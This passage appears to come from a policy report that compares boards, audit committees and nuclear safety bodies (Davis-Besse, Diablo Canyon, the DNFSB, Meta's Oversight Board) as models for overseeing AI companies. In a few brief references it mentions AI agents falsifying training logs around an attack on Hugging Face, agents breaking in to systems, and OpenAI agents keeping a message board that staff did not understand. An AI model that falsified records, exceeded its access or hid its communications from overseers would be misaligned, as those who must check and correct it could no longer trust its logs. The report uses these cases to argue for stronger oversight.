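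The court applied a duty from an earlier Delaware case, *Caremark* (1996), which requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system of oversight and then to monitor it. The American Agricultural Law Association's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* quotes the requirement that directors "try" to put in place "a reasonable board-level system of monitoring and compliance". The court regarded food safety as so central to an ice-cream company that the board needed some system for monitoring it.

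Blue Bell's directors pointed out that federal and state regulators already inspected the company's plants. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains that the court rejected this defence because nominal compliance with regulations doesn't show that the board itself monitored anything. The same reasoning would apply to an AI company that filed every report a regulator required but whose board never discussed its models' failures.

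Marchand used a shareholder's statutory right to inspect a company's books and records to get evidence for his claim. The records helped him because of what was missing from them. An AI safety committee could likewise compare old minutes and briefing papers with the incident list to see which incidents were never reported to the board.

The decision has limited force. The court ruled only on a motion to dismiss, so it took Marchand's factual allegations as true and decided that the case could proceed. *Caremark* itself, as quoted by Sullivan & Cromwell, described such claims as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a judgment. Directors also have wide discretion in designing their system. Enron's board had a committee, a schedule and an annual review of the Fastow deals, which would probably have met the requirement to set up a system. So a claim against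 its directors would have had to show that they consciously failed to monitor that system.

The duty could still improve what an AI committee learns, because directors who want to protect themselves have a reason to ask management for regular reports on dangerous incidents. At OpenAI, those reports would also reach the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, though management would still decide which incidents to include.

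### Where accounting is easier to check than AI

An auditor compares a company's accounts with settled accounting principles. These leave room for judgement, but an outside director can still ask whether a particular accounting treatment complies and expect a fairly definite answer. There is no agreed limit, for example, on how often an AI model may exceed its instructions before it is unfit for release. If a committee's expert says a model fails too often, management can find another expert who disagrees, and the members have no common standard for choosing between them.

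Enron shows what can happen when an audit committee oversees practices that accounting standards don't adequately cover. According to the Senate subcommittee, Enron's corporate secretary noted at a 2001 meeting that "accounting rules have not kept up" with the company's practices in a number of areas. In those areas, the directors relied on assurances from Andersen, its auditor. Much of an AI safety committee's work also involves practices that existing standards don't adequately cover.

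The audit committee also chooses its auditor from a licensed profession. An accounting firm that approves false accounts can lose its right to practise, and Andersen gave up auditing listed companies in 2002. AI evaluators have reputations to protect but are not licensed. There are also very few of them, so a committee unhappy with one might struggle to find a replacement that has the right skills and has not recently worked for the same company.

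Financial records are also easier to verify. US law requires listed companies to keep books that accurately reflect their transactions, and an auditor can often check an entry with an outside party, such as the bank that received a payment. A training log usually has no matching copy elsewhere. The events around the Hugging Face attack showed that a company can wipe such records by accident and that its agents can falsify them. Even a committee with money for excellent evaluators could find that the evidence no longer existed, so any duty to keep logs should also require the company to store them where neither its engineers nor its models can change them.

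Accountants can also correct past errors. In November 2001 Enron restated its accounts back to 1997, which corrected the figures, though far too late for its shareholders. A company can't undo a break-in by its AI agents this way. An annual audit of last year's models would therefore come too late for many important decisions, and a safety committee would have to pay for checks during training and testing.

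The funding clause needs the least change, because a committee can set a budget without settled standards or a licensed profession. A legislator could copy it almost word for word and add permanent technical staff to the list of things the company must pay for.

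## The nuclear review board at Davis-Besse

Audit committees mostly check figures. US nuclear operators have long used similar bodies, called review boards, to check how they run their reactors. A board usually combines senior company staff with a few outside experts, such as retired executives and former regulators, who visit a few times a year. The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had a Company Nuclear Review Board that met routinely, but leaking acid still ate through the reactor's steel lid before anyone stopped it.

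These boards began as a licence condition. A US reactor's licence includes technical specifications, which are the detailed rules for running it. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published a standard version that required a review group with expertise in fields including chemistry and metallurgy. The group had to meet at least every six months once the reactor had run for a year, and people in charge of operating the reactor could be only a minority of the quorum. It reviewed certain changes to the plant, breaches of the rules and significant abnormal events, oversaw audits, and reported to a senior executive. In the mid-1990s the NRC let operators move these provisions into their quality assurance programmes, which they could amend more easily.

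The standard rules gave the group no budget or permanent staff of its own, and let the group's head decide when to use outside consultants. They also didn't require members to look at any equipment themselves, so a board could comply by reading reports twice a year.

### A cavity in the reactor head

At a plant like Davis-Besse, the water that cools the reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Metal tubes called nozzles pass through the reactor's lid, or vessel head. If a nozzle cracks, water escapes, turns to steam and leaves boric acid behind. Dry boric acid does little harm, but a wet deposit can corrode ordinary steel very quickly.

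On 5 March 2002, workers were repairing a cracked nozzle when it tipped to one side. Underneath, they found a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches, about the area of a postcard. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (2002) says the cavity went through all 6.63 inches of carbon steel, down to a thin stainless steel lining. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reported that 6.35 millimetres of metal remained, where there should have been about 165 millimetres of carbon steel. The lining had held the reactor's full pressure, although it was not designed to. The NRC's *News and Correspondence for 2002* records that the company reported a crack in the lining in September.

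If the lining had burst, cooling water would have poured out of the reactor, and the plant would have had to rely on its emergency systems. No accident happened, but Congress's audit office, GAO (2004), called the damage the most serious safety issue at a US commercial nuclear plant since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Workers found the missing steel in the head largely by luck, while looking for cracks in the nozzles.

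Warning signs had built up for years. David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, told Ideastream (2002) that by 1998 boric acid lay so thick on the vessel that staff couldn't see the metal. EHS Today, a workplace safety magazine, wrote that the problem went unchecked for more than four years. The cavity's growth rate is less certain. The NRC's task force cited tests in which boric acid solutions ate away about 4 inches of steel a year. At that rate the acid would need about 20 months to get through the head, slightly less than the time between the refuelling shutdown of April 2000 and the next one in February 2002. The cavity could have been small or absent when staff last had a good chance to look, though they could have found the leak that caused it.

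### People inside the plant who had seen the signs

At a public meeting on 15 August 2002, executives of FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC), which ran Davis-Besse, explained the failure to the regulator. According to the transcript (NRC, 2002), FENOC's chief operating officer, Lew Myers, said that quality assurance staff had warned in about 1999 that the plant was explaining its problems badly and that many of them kept coming back. He admitted that senior managers "didn't do much with that".

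A year later, in 2000, the same quality staff reported that the vessel head had been cleaned thoroughly, but Myers said it was obvious that the person responsible "never really went down at the head". A review board that read this report would have received wrong information from a supposedly independent source.

Davis-Besse had also had an independent safety engineering group, whose engineers reviewed the plant's work from a safety viewpoint. Just before the plant's twelfth refuelling shutdown, in 2000, somebody asked the group whether a change to the steel structure above the head could wait until the fourteenth. The change would have made the head easier to inspect and clean. Mario DeStefano, one of FENOC's investigators, said the group seemed uneasy and asked whether the work could happen sooner, but eventually agreed to the delay. John Grobe, the NRC official who was chairing, remarked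 that even this group had focused on production, and DeStefano agreed that it had in this case.

The engineers in that group knew about the proposed delay and voiced doubts about it, but then accepted it, apparently without being overruled. An AI safety committee could easily do the same if the head of research assured it that a missing test could wait for the next model.

### Where the review board was

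Grobe's colleagues also asked about the outside reviewers. Myers replied that FENOC had brought in Darrell Eisenhut, a former NRC official, to assess the Company Nuclear Review Board and would probably make some changes. Myers was struck by the timing of the board's visits. The board met routinely, but the plant didn't normally bring members in while staff were carrying out programmes such as boric acid inspections, because everyone was too busy with the shutdown.

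Staff can examine the vessel head properly only when the reactor is off, so board members who visited between shutdowns could talk to managers and read reports but couldn't look at the head. This was a serious weakness, because they had to rely on the staff's written accounts of its condition. Myers thought a shutdown might be a good time to bring some members in to see how well the programmes worked, but he didn't think many other companies did this.

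Myers's remarks partly support the claim that the outside members depended on the company for their information. He didn't say what Eisenhut had concluded, which papers the members had received, or whether any of them had ever asked about boric acid. He also had some reason to prefer scheduling as the explanation, since bad timing is easier to fix than a board that asks weak questions. His account makes it very likely that members hadn't inspected the head themselves, but it doesn't show that managers hid the deposits from them.

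Managers may not have needed to hide anything from the board. Staff at the plant filed 3,478 condition reports in 2001, each describing a possible problem, according to FENOC's *Davis-Besse Management and Human Performance Improvement Plan* (2002). A board that met four times a year would have had about 870 new reports to read before each meeting. Nobody would expect part-time members to read them all, so somebody at the plant had to choose the important ones.

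That choice was one of the things that went wrong. FENOC listed "low categorization of conditions" among the root causes of the failure, meaning that staff rated problems as less serious than they were. An internal committee meant to check these ratings met about once a month at Davis-Besse and looked mainly at the higher-level reports. At Beaver Valley, another FENOC plant, the equivalent committee met weekly and also read many of the lower-level ones. If staff gave a report on boric acid a low rating, it might never reach an outside expert, even though everyone involved had followed the procedure honestly.

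An AI company that ranks its incidents by severity has the same problem. A committee that receives only the top category will miss serious incidents that staff have rated too low. Reading a random sample of 20 low-rated incidents before each meeting would take a few hours and give members some idea of how reliable the ratings are.

### Would the members have understood what they saw?

If the board had visited during the 2000 shutdown and someone had shown its members the deposits, they might well have been no more alarmed than anyone else. The NRC and the industry knew that boric acid collected on vessel heads and regarded it as something to clean up. They expected escaping water to turn to steam and leave dry crystals, which would hardly damage the steel. Some people at the NRC knew about the tests that pointed to corrosion of 4 inches a year, but most of its staff did not.

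In 1993, groups representing the plants' owners concluded that staff would discover any acid corrosion of the reactor vessel head during regular inspections, well before it became dangerous, and the NRC agreed. Outside members with careers in the same industry would probably have absorbed this view long before they joined the board, and more documents from the company would have done little to change it.

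But the 1993 argument depended on the inspections being done properly, and the members could have checked that without knowing anything about corrosion rates. They only needed to stand near the head and ask whether anyone could see the metal. The NRC task force later criticised its own agency for accepting the industry's position without verifying how well plants carried out their corrosion programmes. The shared assumption and the lack of direct observation made each other worse, because the members had no reason to doubt the inspections and weren't there when doubts might have occurred to them.

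Lack of time alone seems to me the weakest of the rival explanations. Members could not have read every condition report, but one of them could easily have spent a day at the plant in April 2000. The board apparently spent its time on the wrong days. Lack of time does help explain why members needed someone, in this case a company employee, to tell them which day mattered.

The case also differs from the one in Aghion and Tirole's theory, where management knows the options and the committee doesn't. At Davis-Besse, senior managers don't seem to have known that the head was corroding. In the earlier formula, both *E* and *e* were low. A committee that relies on management for information won't learn about problems management has missed, and even a fully candid briefing at Davis-Besse would have left out the cavity.

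### What the regulator missed

The NRC had advantages that no part-time board could match. It stations inspectors permanently at every US nuclear plant, and it can order a reactor to shut down. Yet GAO's report reproduces a picture of rust and boric acid on the Davis-Besse reactor head that was shown to the plant's resident inspector during the 2000 shutdown. At least one outsider had therefore seen direct evidence of corrosion almost two years before the discovery.

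In late 2001, NRC staff started to prepare an order to close Davis-Besse. Inspectors had found dangerous cracks in nozzles at a similar plant, Oconee, and the agency had asked the operators of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their own nozzles by the end of the year, but FENOC wanted to wait until its planned shutdown in the spring. After FENOC supplied more information, the agency let the plant run until 16 February 2002 with some extra precautions.

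Some of what FENOC told the NRC that autumn was false. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution and acknowledged that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false representations to the NRC about whether the plant was safe to keep running. This is the case's strongest evidence that relying on a company's own account is dangerous, because a review board with no legal powers could have received the same false information as a regulator with the power to close the plant.

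The NRC also missed genuine evidence from its resident inspector in 2000. The task force concluded that the damage was preventable, and that nobody prevented it because the NRC, the plant and the industry had failed to follow up on experience elsewhere, the plant had failed to give safety problems proper attention, and the NRC had failed to put together information it already had. Sam Collins, a senior NRC official, told Ideastream Public Media (2002) that the agency had found something it didn't suspect, and that "you can't ever assume that you know it all".

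The resident inspector's experience is a reason for AI committees not to expect too much from access. Someone with access to the building still needs to recognize an alarming picture, and needs a colleague at headquarters who has read the relevant tests. In May 2026, OpenAI staff likewise noticed signs of their agents' message board but didn't understand them.

### What changed afterwards

In its September 2002 improvement plan, FENOC promised to strengthen the Company Nuclear Review Board permanently, along with several other groups. The entry reads only "Improvements in the Company Nuclear Review Board" and doesn't specify whether members would start attending shutdowns. The plan did not promise them staff or a budget.

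The company also created a new Restart Overview Panel of industry experts and a local representative. Myers said FENOC wouldn't ask the NRC for permission to restart until it was satisfied with its reforms, and that FENOC wanted the panel to say it was comfortable too. But the panel reported to Myers and two other executives, and it could hold up a restart only if they kept their promise.

At least one review board member also took part in the inquiry. FENOC's root-cause report of April 2002 lists John B. Martin of the "Corporate Nuclear Review Board" among the people who assessed management's decisions. He was apparently the Jack Martin whom Myers named as a member of the restart panel. He would have brought useful knowledge of the plant to both jobs, but an inquiry into why warnings went unheeded may have to examine the board too, and a board member is badly placed to do that.

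During an inspection that lasted most of 2003, NRC inspectors read one of the board's agendas and watched one of its meetings (NRC, 2004). They treated the meeting as an ordinary plant activity where they could see whether managers were applying what they had learned. They found that FENOC's reforms had improved the plant's attitude to safety overall, but that some groups of workers had given more negative answers in November 2003 than in March.

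Worker surveys had been misleading before. FENOC surveyed its staff three times with the same questions, the second time in January 2002, about two months before the discovery.

| Share of workers who agreed | 1999 | January 2002 | August 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They could challenge a management decision that wasn't cautious enough | 48% | 81% | 70% |
| They could raise safety or quality concerns without fear of retaliation | 73% | 89% | 72% |
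| Management was willing to listen to problems | 47% | 72% | 63% |
| Management encouraged constructive criticism | 44% | 70% | 52% |

An outside member who saw the January figures would have concluded that the plant's managers were getting much better at listening to bad news, even though the reactor was running with a hole in its vessel head. The August survey added a question about whether management cared more about safety and quality concerns than about cost and schedule, and only 39 per cent agreed. Workers may have changed their minds after the hole was discovered, or they may have felt freer to answer honestly. Either way, a good survey result can't replace inspecting the equipment, and an AI committee should be similarly careful with a staff survey that management has commissioned.

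### The warning before Three Mile Island

Davis-Besse had already come up in the best-known American inquiry into a nuclear accident, the one into Three Mile Island. In September 1977 a relief valve at Davis-Besse stuck open, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the mistake in time. In March 1979 a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there made much the same mistake, and part of the core melted.

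President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. It found that an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactors there and at Davis-Besse, had understood the danger after the 1977 incident at Davis-Besse. Thirteen months before the accident, he urged his company to send operators clear new instructions, but it sent none. NRC staff had also identified the risk of such an operator error, but the agency hadn't warned the plants. The commission complained that people in the industry often raised and studied important safety problems without resolving them, and that the lessons didn't reach those who most needed them.

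The Kemeny Commission recommended that every nuclear company have a separate safety group reporting to high-level management, and that the industry systematically collect and analyse experience from all plants. The NRC later required independent safety engineering groups at new plants. Davis-Besse, an older plant, had one for a time, but it no longer existed by 2002.

The commission's second recommendation fits the later case even better. Plants had reported boric acid damage for more than 30 years before the discovery, and French engineers had found the first cracked nozzle of this kind in 1991. Even with every document in the building, a review board at Davis-Besse could still have missed the significance of the deposits if nobody had told it what other plants had learned. An AI safety committee would have the same difficulty, so it would need access to incident reports from outside its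 own company.

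## Nuclear safety bodies with their own staff and legal access

The review board at Davis-Besse had no staff or budget of its own, and its members didn't normally visit at times when they could have looked at the reactor head. Three other American nuclear bodies have some of what that board lacked. The Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee monitors one power plant in California, with three part-time members and hired experts. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) monitors the federal government's nuclear weapons sites, with full-time members, engineers and a legal right of access. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which has part-time expert members and permanent staff, advises the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator. None of the three can order changes to how a nuclear plant is run.

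### Three part-time members at Diablo Canyon

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) runs Diablo Canyon, California's last working nuclear power plant. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates PG&E's prices, describes the plant's safety committee as an independent body of three paid members. The governor, the attorney general and the chair of the state's Energy Commission each appoint one. The members can request documents from PG&E. They also visit the plant, hold public meetings and publish findings and recommendations once a year.

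The committee sends consultants as well as members on its fact-finding visits, according to KCBX's *A public meeting in Avila Beach will focus on Diablo Canyon* (2026). The consultants, who work for the committee rather than PG&E, partly make up for the members' limited hours because they can spend days on one technical subject and then tell the members what to ask about it.

Electricity customers pay most of the committee's budget, through a charge that applies even if they switch supplier. The charge comes from SB 846, a 2022 state law that let the plant run past its planned closing date. PG&E's shareholders therefore gain very little if the committee spends less. The company still files some of the paperwork, since the CPUC document on the 2025–26 budget cites a PG&E filing.

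The committee's work on earthquakes shows how it pursues a doubt about the plant. The matter came up at a public hearing in June 2025, when the members heard from Peter Bird, an expert for a local group that opposes the plant. According to the group's newsletter, Mothers for Peace (2025), PG&E admitted at the hearing that it had never evaluated whether an earthquake on an active fault directly under the plant could destroy it. The committee had three earthquake consultants, Thomas Jordan, Scott Marshall and Michael Oskin, reviewing the seismic hazard at the site. They were scheduled to present their results and continuing work to the public on 22 October 2025, according to an agenda posted by Mothers for Peace.

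Under section 712.1 of the California Public Utilities Code, the committee sends its annual findings to the legislature, the governor, the CPUC, the Energy Commission, the NRC and PG&E. PG&E must respond every year and send its response to the same public bodies. It could satisfy this duty by explaining why it considers its existing earthquake studies good enough, but it would have to do so in writing, to readers including the CPUC, which sets its prices, and the NRC, which can shut the plant.

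The account of PG&E's admission comes from opponents and summarizes a technical exchange in one sentence. PG&E may have meant that it had studied the fault in some other way. Even so, three part-time members heard a serious criticism from a scientist the company hadn't chosen, and the company had to answer it in front of an audience. A review board that met only with managers would probably never have heard from Bird. An AI safety committee could hold similar hearings for outside researchers who find flaws in a released model, though these would be much less useful for a model that nobody outside the company has seen.

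The committee also hears from the regulator, the NRC. The committee's October 2025 agenda included updates on NRC inspection reports, notices of violation and open issues raised by the NRC's resident inspectors. The NRC's notice of the June 2026 meeting scheduled ten minutes for NRC staff to present their assessment of the plant's safety in 2025, so members could compare the NRC's view with PG&E's. AI companies have no equivalent of the resident inspector, so an AI committee would have to pay for a second source of safety information itself.

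The committee has access and expert advice but no control over when PG&E acts. In April 2025 PG&E removed a metal capsule from one of the reactors so laboratories could test how far radiation had weakened the reactor vessel. Mothers for Peace says this took 20 years. The committee existed throughout but had no power to order the test. If a company puts off a test, a committee like this one can complain about the delay every year but can't find out what the test would have shown.

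### A full-time board for the weapons sites

The Department of Energy (DOE) owns the sites where contractors make and dismantle American nuclear weapons, and it also sets and enforces the safety rules there. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in 1988 to give the Secretary of Energy independent advice. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent. According to the DNFSB, they must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

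GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) describes the DNFSB, which has far more staff than any AI safety committee is known to have. In fiscal 2019, about 65 of its 90 staff worked in its technical office. It had ten posts for resident inspectors, who work at five of the ten sites it oversees and report weekly. *After Turf Wars, DNFSB, DOE Working on Info-Sharing Accord* (Leone, 2020) put its budget at roughly $30 million a year. That is at most $200,000 for each of the more than 150 facilities it oversaw at the time, less than Brundage and colleagues' estimate for the cheapest kind of AI audit. Congress funds the DNFSB, so it doesn't depend on DOE for money.

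The staff use their access often. At the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, they made about 4,250 document requests between January 2017 and July 2020, or more than 20 a week.

The DNFSB can issue formal recommendations, which the Secretary must accept or reject in writing with published reasons. It can also require the Secretary to report to it on a subject, and it has subpoena powers, but it can't set rules or impose penalties. In February 2019 it issued a recommendation about hazards at the Pantex Plant in Texas, where workers assemble and take apart nuclear weapons. DOE accepted that it had to act but drew up a plan without talking to the DNFSB's staff, who found it inadequate. The DNFSB repeated its recommendation and held a public meeting in December, after which DOE agreed to write a new plan. In September 2020 the DNFSB said the new plan addressed its concerns.

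After 19 months, the DNFSB got a better plan, even though it had no power to impose one. It relied on engineers who could tell that the first plan was inadequate. A committee without such engineers might have been satisfied that a plan existed and not pressed for a better one.

### How Order 140.1 narrowed the right of access

In May 2018 DOE issued Order 140.1, which told its staff and contractors how to deal with the DNFSB. DOE wrote the order alone, though it had developed the first version of the manual it replaced with the DNFSB in 1996. The DNFSB formally asked for the draft in December 2017 and received it on 26 April 2018, 18 days before the order came out. DOE accepted some of the DNFSB's suggestions but rejected those on the most important restrictions.

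The law then required the Secretary to give the DNFSB "ready access to such facilities, personnel, and information as the Board considers necessary". DOE's Order 140.1 provided for ready access "as necessary". By leaving out "the Board considers", DOE gave itself the power to decide what its overseer needed to see. The table compares the order with the law as it stood before and after the defence authorization act for fiscal 2020 amended it in December 2019.

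| Subject | Law in 2018 | Order 140.1 | Law from December 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges what the DNFSB needs | The DNFSB | DOE | The DNFSB |
| Standard of access | "Ready access" | "Ready access" | "Prompt and unfettered access" |
| Drafts and internal deliberations | No exception | DOE could refuse | The DNFSB has access |
| Lower-hazard facilities | No exception | Exempt from oversight | The DNFSB has access whatever the hazard rating |
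| Workers at the sites | "Public" left undefined, but long understood to include them | Excluded | Included |
| Grounds for refusal | A person lacks clearance or doesn't need the information for their duties | Those two, plus drafts, privileged records and privacy | Only those two |

The order's restriction on worker safety had the widest consequences. DOE defined public safety as the safety of people beyond a site's boundary, so an accident that could kill only workers on site would have fallen outside the DNFSB's remit. Yet DOE had accepted at least seven DNFSB recommendations on worker safety since 1990 without disputing the board's authority to make them. DOE used similar reasoning to justify the exemption for lower-hazard facilities, arguing in a presentation on the order that they pose only local risks, not risks to the public. The DNFSB replied in a letter that the law gave it, not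 DOE, the authority to decide which facilities mattered.

In the same presentation, DOE told contractors to answer the DNFSB's requests only when a DOE liaison formally assigned them the task. Inspectors and contractors at several sites told GAO it was no longer clear whether contractor staff could talk to the DNFSB on their own. The effect on a worker with a safety concern would be much like that of OpenAI's list of employees approved to talk to Apollo's evaluators.

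DOE had reasons for the change, some better than others. Its manual was out of date and wrongly let the DNFSB accept or reject DOE's plans for carrying out recommendations, a power the law doesn't contain. Senior officials thought the manual had blurred the line between an adviser and the department responsible for safety. In 2017, the directors of the national laboratories complained that DOE was applying the DNFSB's recommendations to places that had nothing to do with weapons, which slowed research and cost money. The complaint was fair, but it was about DOE's own practices, and DOE could have dealt with it by telling the laboratories which recommendations applied to them, without restricting what the DNFSB could see.

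Officials also argued that the order couldn't limit the DNFSB, because it instructed only DOE's own people. This was formally correct, but the DNFSB relies on those people to let its staff into facilities and send it documents, so an instruction to them can make its right of access worthless without any change in the law. In April 2019 the DNFSB's chairman, Bruce Hamilton, testified that he saw little direct risk to its access but worried that it might have to rely on stronger tools such as subpoenas, which would slow its work.

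### Two years to get back into a meeting

A dispute at Pantex over whether DNFSB staff could attend safety discussions lasted almost two years. Before work on a nuclear weapon goes ahead, groups of experts there hear briefings, watch demonstrations and then discuss whether the safety measures are adequate. Official reports mention DNFSB staff attending these discussions from 1993 to 2018. In May 2018 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that runs the weapons programme, told the staff that they could no longer attend.

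NNSA said that the experts needed to speak freely and that its own leaders stayed away for the same reason. It offered to brief the DNFSB after each discussion. An AI company could reasonably have the same concern, that its engineers would say less with a committee's staff in the room. But DNFSB staff had been attending for about 25 years, so DOE should have been able to give examples of experts who kept quiet because of them.

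In October 2019 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) rejected the offer of briefings, arguing that its staff couldn't analyse anything independently if they heard only other people's descriptions. Someone who attends the discussion can hear an expert raise a doubt and then drop it after a colleague objects. A briefing would probably leave that out.

In December 2019 Congress confirmed that the DNFSB may see deliberative information. In April 2020 an NNSA official still refused to let a resident inspector observe a discussion, citing Order 140.1, which DOE hadn't yet replaced. The DNFSB's chairman wrote to the Secretary of Energy on 16 April, and a week later NNSA agreed to let the staff back in, on a trial basis and only as observers. This was 23 months after the first refusal. By then the DNFSB had held three public hearings on the order and obtained an amendment to federal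 law.

Delays to documents were more ordinary and perhaps did as much harm. At Savannah River, NNSA's office required five senior managers to review each document before it went to the DNFSB's headquarters. DOE's cleanup office at the same site let contractors reply directly as long as it knew about the reply. NNSA's typical response time rose more after the order, even though the cleanup office received nearly seven times as many requests. Both offices worked under the same law and the same order, so the difference seems to have come mainly from how many managers had to approve each reply.

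At Los Alamos, in New Mexico, the cleanup office was the slow one. In January 2020 the DNFSB wrote to the Secretary about five unanswered requests, some of them from the previous September. DOE replied that it had supplied the material or settled the matter between 24 and 29 January, within a few days of the letter, so it could apparently have done so earlier. Senior officials told GAO that they hadn't known about the delays, while the DNFSB said it had raised them. An AI company could release a new model in the four months that some of those requests took, so an AI committee would need a quicker way to reach someone who can overrule a slow office.

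### What the amendment left to the Secretary

The amended law restored the DNFSB's right to judge what access it needs and made it harder for DOE to refuse. The DNFSB and the Secretary of Energy must also report to Congress every six months on written requests that were refused. But when the two disagree, the Secretary still makes the first decision, and the DNFSB then has to write letters, issue a subpoena or persuade Congress. GAO's account of the amendments doesn't include anyone outside the two agencies who could settle a dispute within days.

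The wording is also ambiguous about when the Secretary may refuse information to a person who doesn't need it for their duties. The DNFSB reads the clause as applying only to individuals, so DOE could exclude one engineer but never the whole DNFSB. Some DOE and NNSA lawyers suggested to GAO that it allows wider refusals. GAO recommended that DOE and the DNFSB agree in writing on what the clause means, and in late 2020 they set up a working group to draft an agreement by February 2021.

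By 2026 the DNFSB was complaining about access again. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reports that the DNFSB's chair wrote to Congress that summer to say it had been unable to get unredacted reports from top officials, schedules of highly hazardous activities and operational databases. The loss of the schedules may be the most damaging, because an inspector who doesn't know when dangerous work will happen can't be there to watch it.

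According to nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), DOE's justification is that the DNFSB lacks jurisdiction. The page is a campaign appeal and calls DOE's claim false, so it is a weak guide to what DOE argued. If it describes DOE's argument correctly, though, DOE has found a way around the amendment. The law gives the DNFSB the access it considers necessary "to carry out its responsibilities", but DOE doesn't need to dispute what is necessary if it can decide how far those responsibilities extend. DOE's 2018 presentation had already claimed a power to refuse requests that lacked a reasonable relationship to the DNFSB's mission. A law for AI committees would face the same problem if it guaranteed access to "safety" information but let the company decide what counts as safety.

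### A board with one member

The DNFSB has also been short of members. It needs three for a quorum, the minimum for taking certain formal decisions. It announced the loss of its quorum in October 2023, according to DNFSB's *Press Releases*, and regained it when Patricia Lee joined in September 2024. Joyce Connery retired early in 2025, which left two members. The acting chairman, Thomas Summers, completed his term on 18 October 2025. That left Lee as the only member, with a term that runs until October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). She was apparently still the only member in August 2026, when nuclear-news counted one.

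The act that strengthened the DNFSB's access contributed to this. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) notes that the act also stopped most members from staying on after their terms end. An exception would have let Summers stay to preserve a quorum, but the Exchange Monitor explained that the board had already lost its quorum. Congress presumably wanted to prevent members from staying for years without a new appointment, but letting them stay until a successor arrived would have been safer.

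*U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) reports that the staff continued to work, including on safety at the Los Alamos plutonium facility. The DNFSB had sent DOE a report on safety there eight days before Summers left. Before leaving, he delegated some powers to senior officials, including the power to demand reports from DOE, according to the Exchange Monitor. But GAO warned that after a year without a quorum, the agency would essentially be able to offer "only nonbinding advice", The Spokesman-Review reported. On that timetable, this would have happened early in 2026.

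Without a quorum, the DNFSB can't issue formal recommendations. The Secretary was always free to reject them but has to answer them in public, whereas the Secretary can ignore a letter from a staff engineer. The Pantex plan improved because DOE had to respond to a recommendation.

Leaving seats empty was enough to weaken the DNFSB this much, without abolishing it or cutting its budget. The president appoints both its members and the Secretary of Energy, whose department they review, and can leave a seat empty without making a decision that anyone has to defend. According to the nuclear-news appeal, recent administrations of both parties are to blame. When it announced Summers's departure, the DNFSB (2025) said only that it looked forward to timely nominations. One of the board seats that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust fills also stood empty for months, although in that case the overseers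 themselves were slow to act.

### The reactor safety committee after May 2025

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviews safety studies and reactor licence applications. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) appoints its members, who are part-time experts, and supplies its permanent staff. The members can study a reactor design in depth without working for the company that wants to build it. The NRC can reject the committee's advice. According to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, the law requires the committee to advise on the hazards of reactors and on whether proposed safety standards are adequate.

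On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to reform the NRC. It requires that the personnel and functions of the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards "shall be reduced to the minimum necessary" to meet the committee's legal obligations (Federal Register, 2025). It also requires the committee to focus on licensing issues that are truly novel or noteworthy. The NRC's summary says "unique, novel and noteworthy", which would be a stricter test if read literally, but this may only be a careless paraphrase.

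Government Executive (2025) quotes a critic, Lyman, who pointed out that the committee had recently added members and expertise to handle applications for new kinds of reactor. The order would force it to lose some of both just as those applications arrived. The committee's duties are set by statute, so the president couldn't repeal them by executive order, but he could order cuts to everything beyond the legal minimum. The NRC, whose work the committee reviews, has to work out how small that minimum is. Any committee whose governing law assigns it a task but no fixed number of staff could face similar cuts.

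The instruction to focus on novel issues is easier to defend. Experts' time is scarce, and if a company applies to build a fifth copy of a reactor the committee has already examined, another full review would probably add little. But somebody has to decide which issues are novel before the committee has looked at them. At Davis-Besse, nearly everyone regarded boric acid on the reactor head as a familiar cleaning problem, so a committee that took only novel questions would not have examined it.

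## Meta's Oversight Board: own money, company-supplied information

Meta's Oversight Board has had money and staff on about the same scale as the DNFSB, but no comparable right to inspect the organization it oversees. It reviews decisions by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to remove posts or leave them up. Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* explains that the board's rulings on individual posts bind the company but its recommendations on wider policy don't. The members, 22 of them in 2022, are mostly professors, lawyers and campaigners with other jobs. Meta doesn't manage their staff, but they learn how Meta reached a decision mainly by asking the company.

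### What the irrevocable trust protects

Meta, then called Facebook, announced $130 million for the Oversight Board in 2019 and set up a trust to hold the money. In July 2022 it promised another $150 million. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta can't take back what it has paid in. The Board says the trustees may use the money only to fund, manage and oversee the Board's operation. According to the Board's *Annual Report 2022*, the trust's administration had about 80 full-time staff by the end of that year, or between three and four for each Board member.

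Unlike a committee that needs management to approve each expense, the Board can't lose money it already holds by issuing a ruling that angers Meta. But the trust has never held enough to last indefinitely, so the Board has had to rely on Meta for a new contribution every two or three years.

| Year | New money from Meta | Staff and budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $130 million | Meta sets up the trust |
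| 2022 | $150 million | The Board finishes hiring, with about 80 staff |
| 2024 | $30 million, or at least $30 million a year for three years | Planned layoffs and "targeted budget cuts" |
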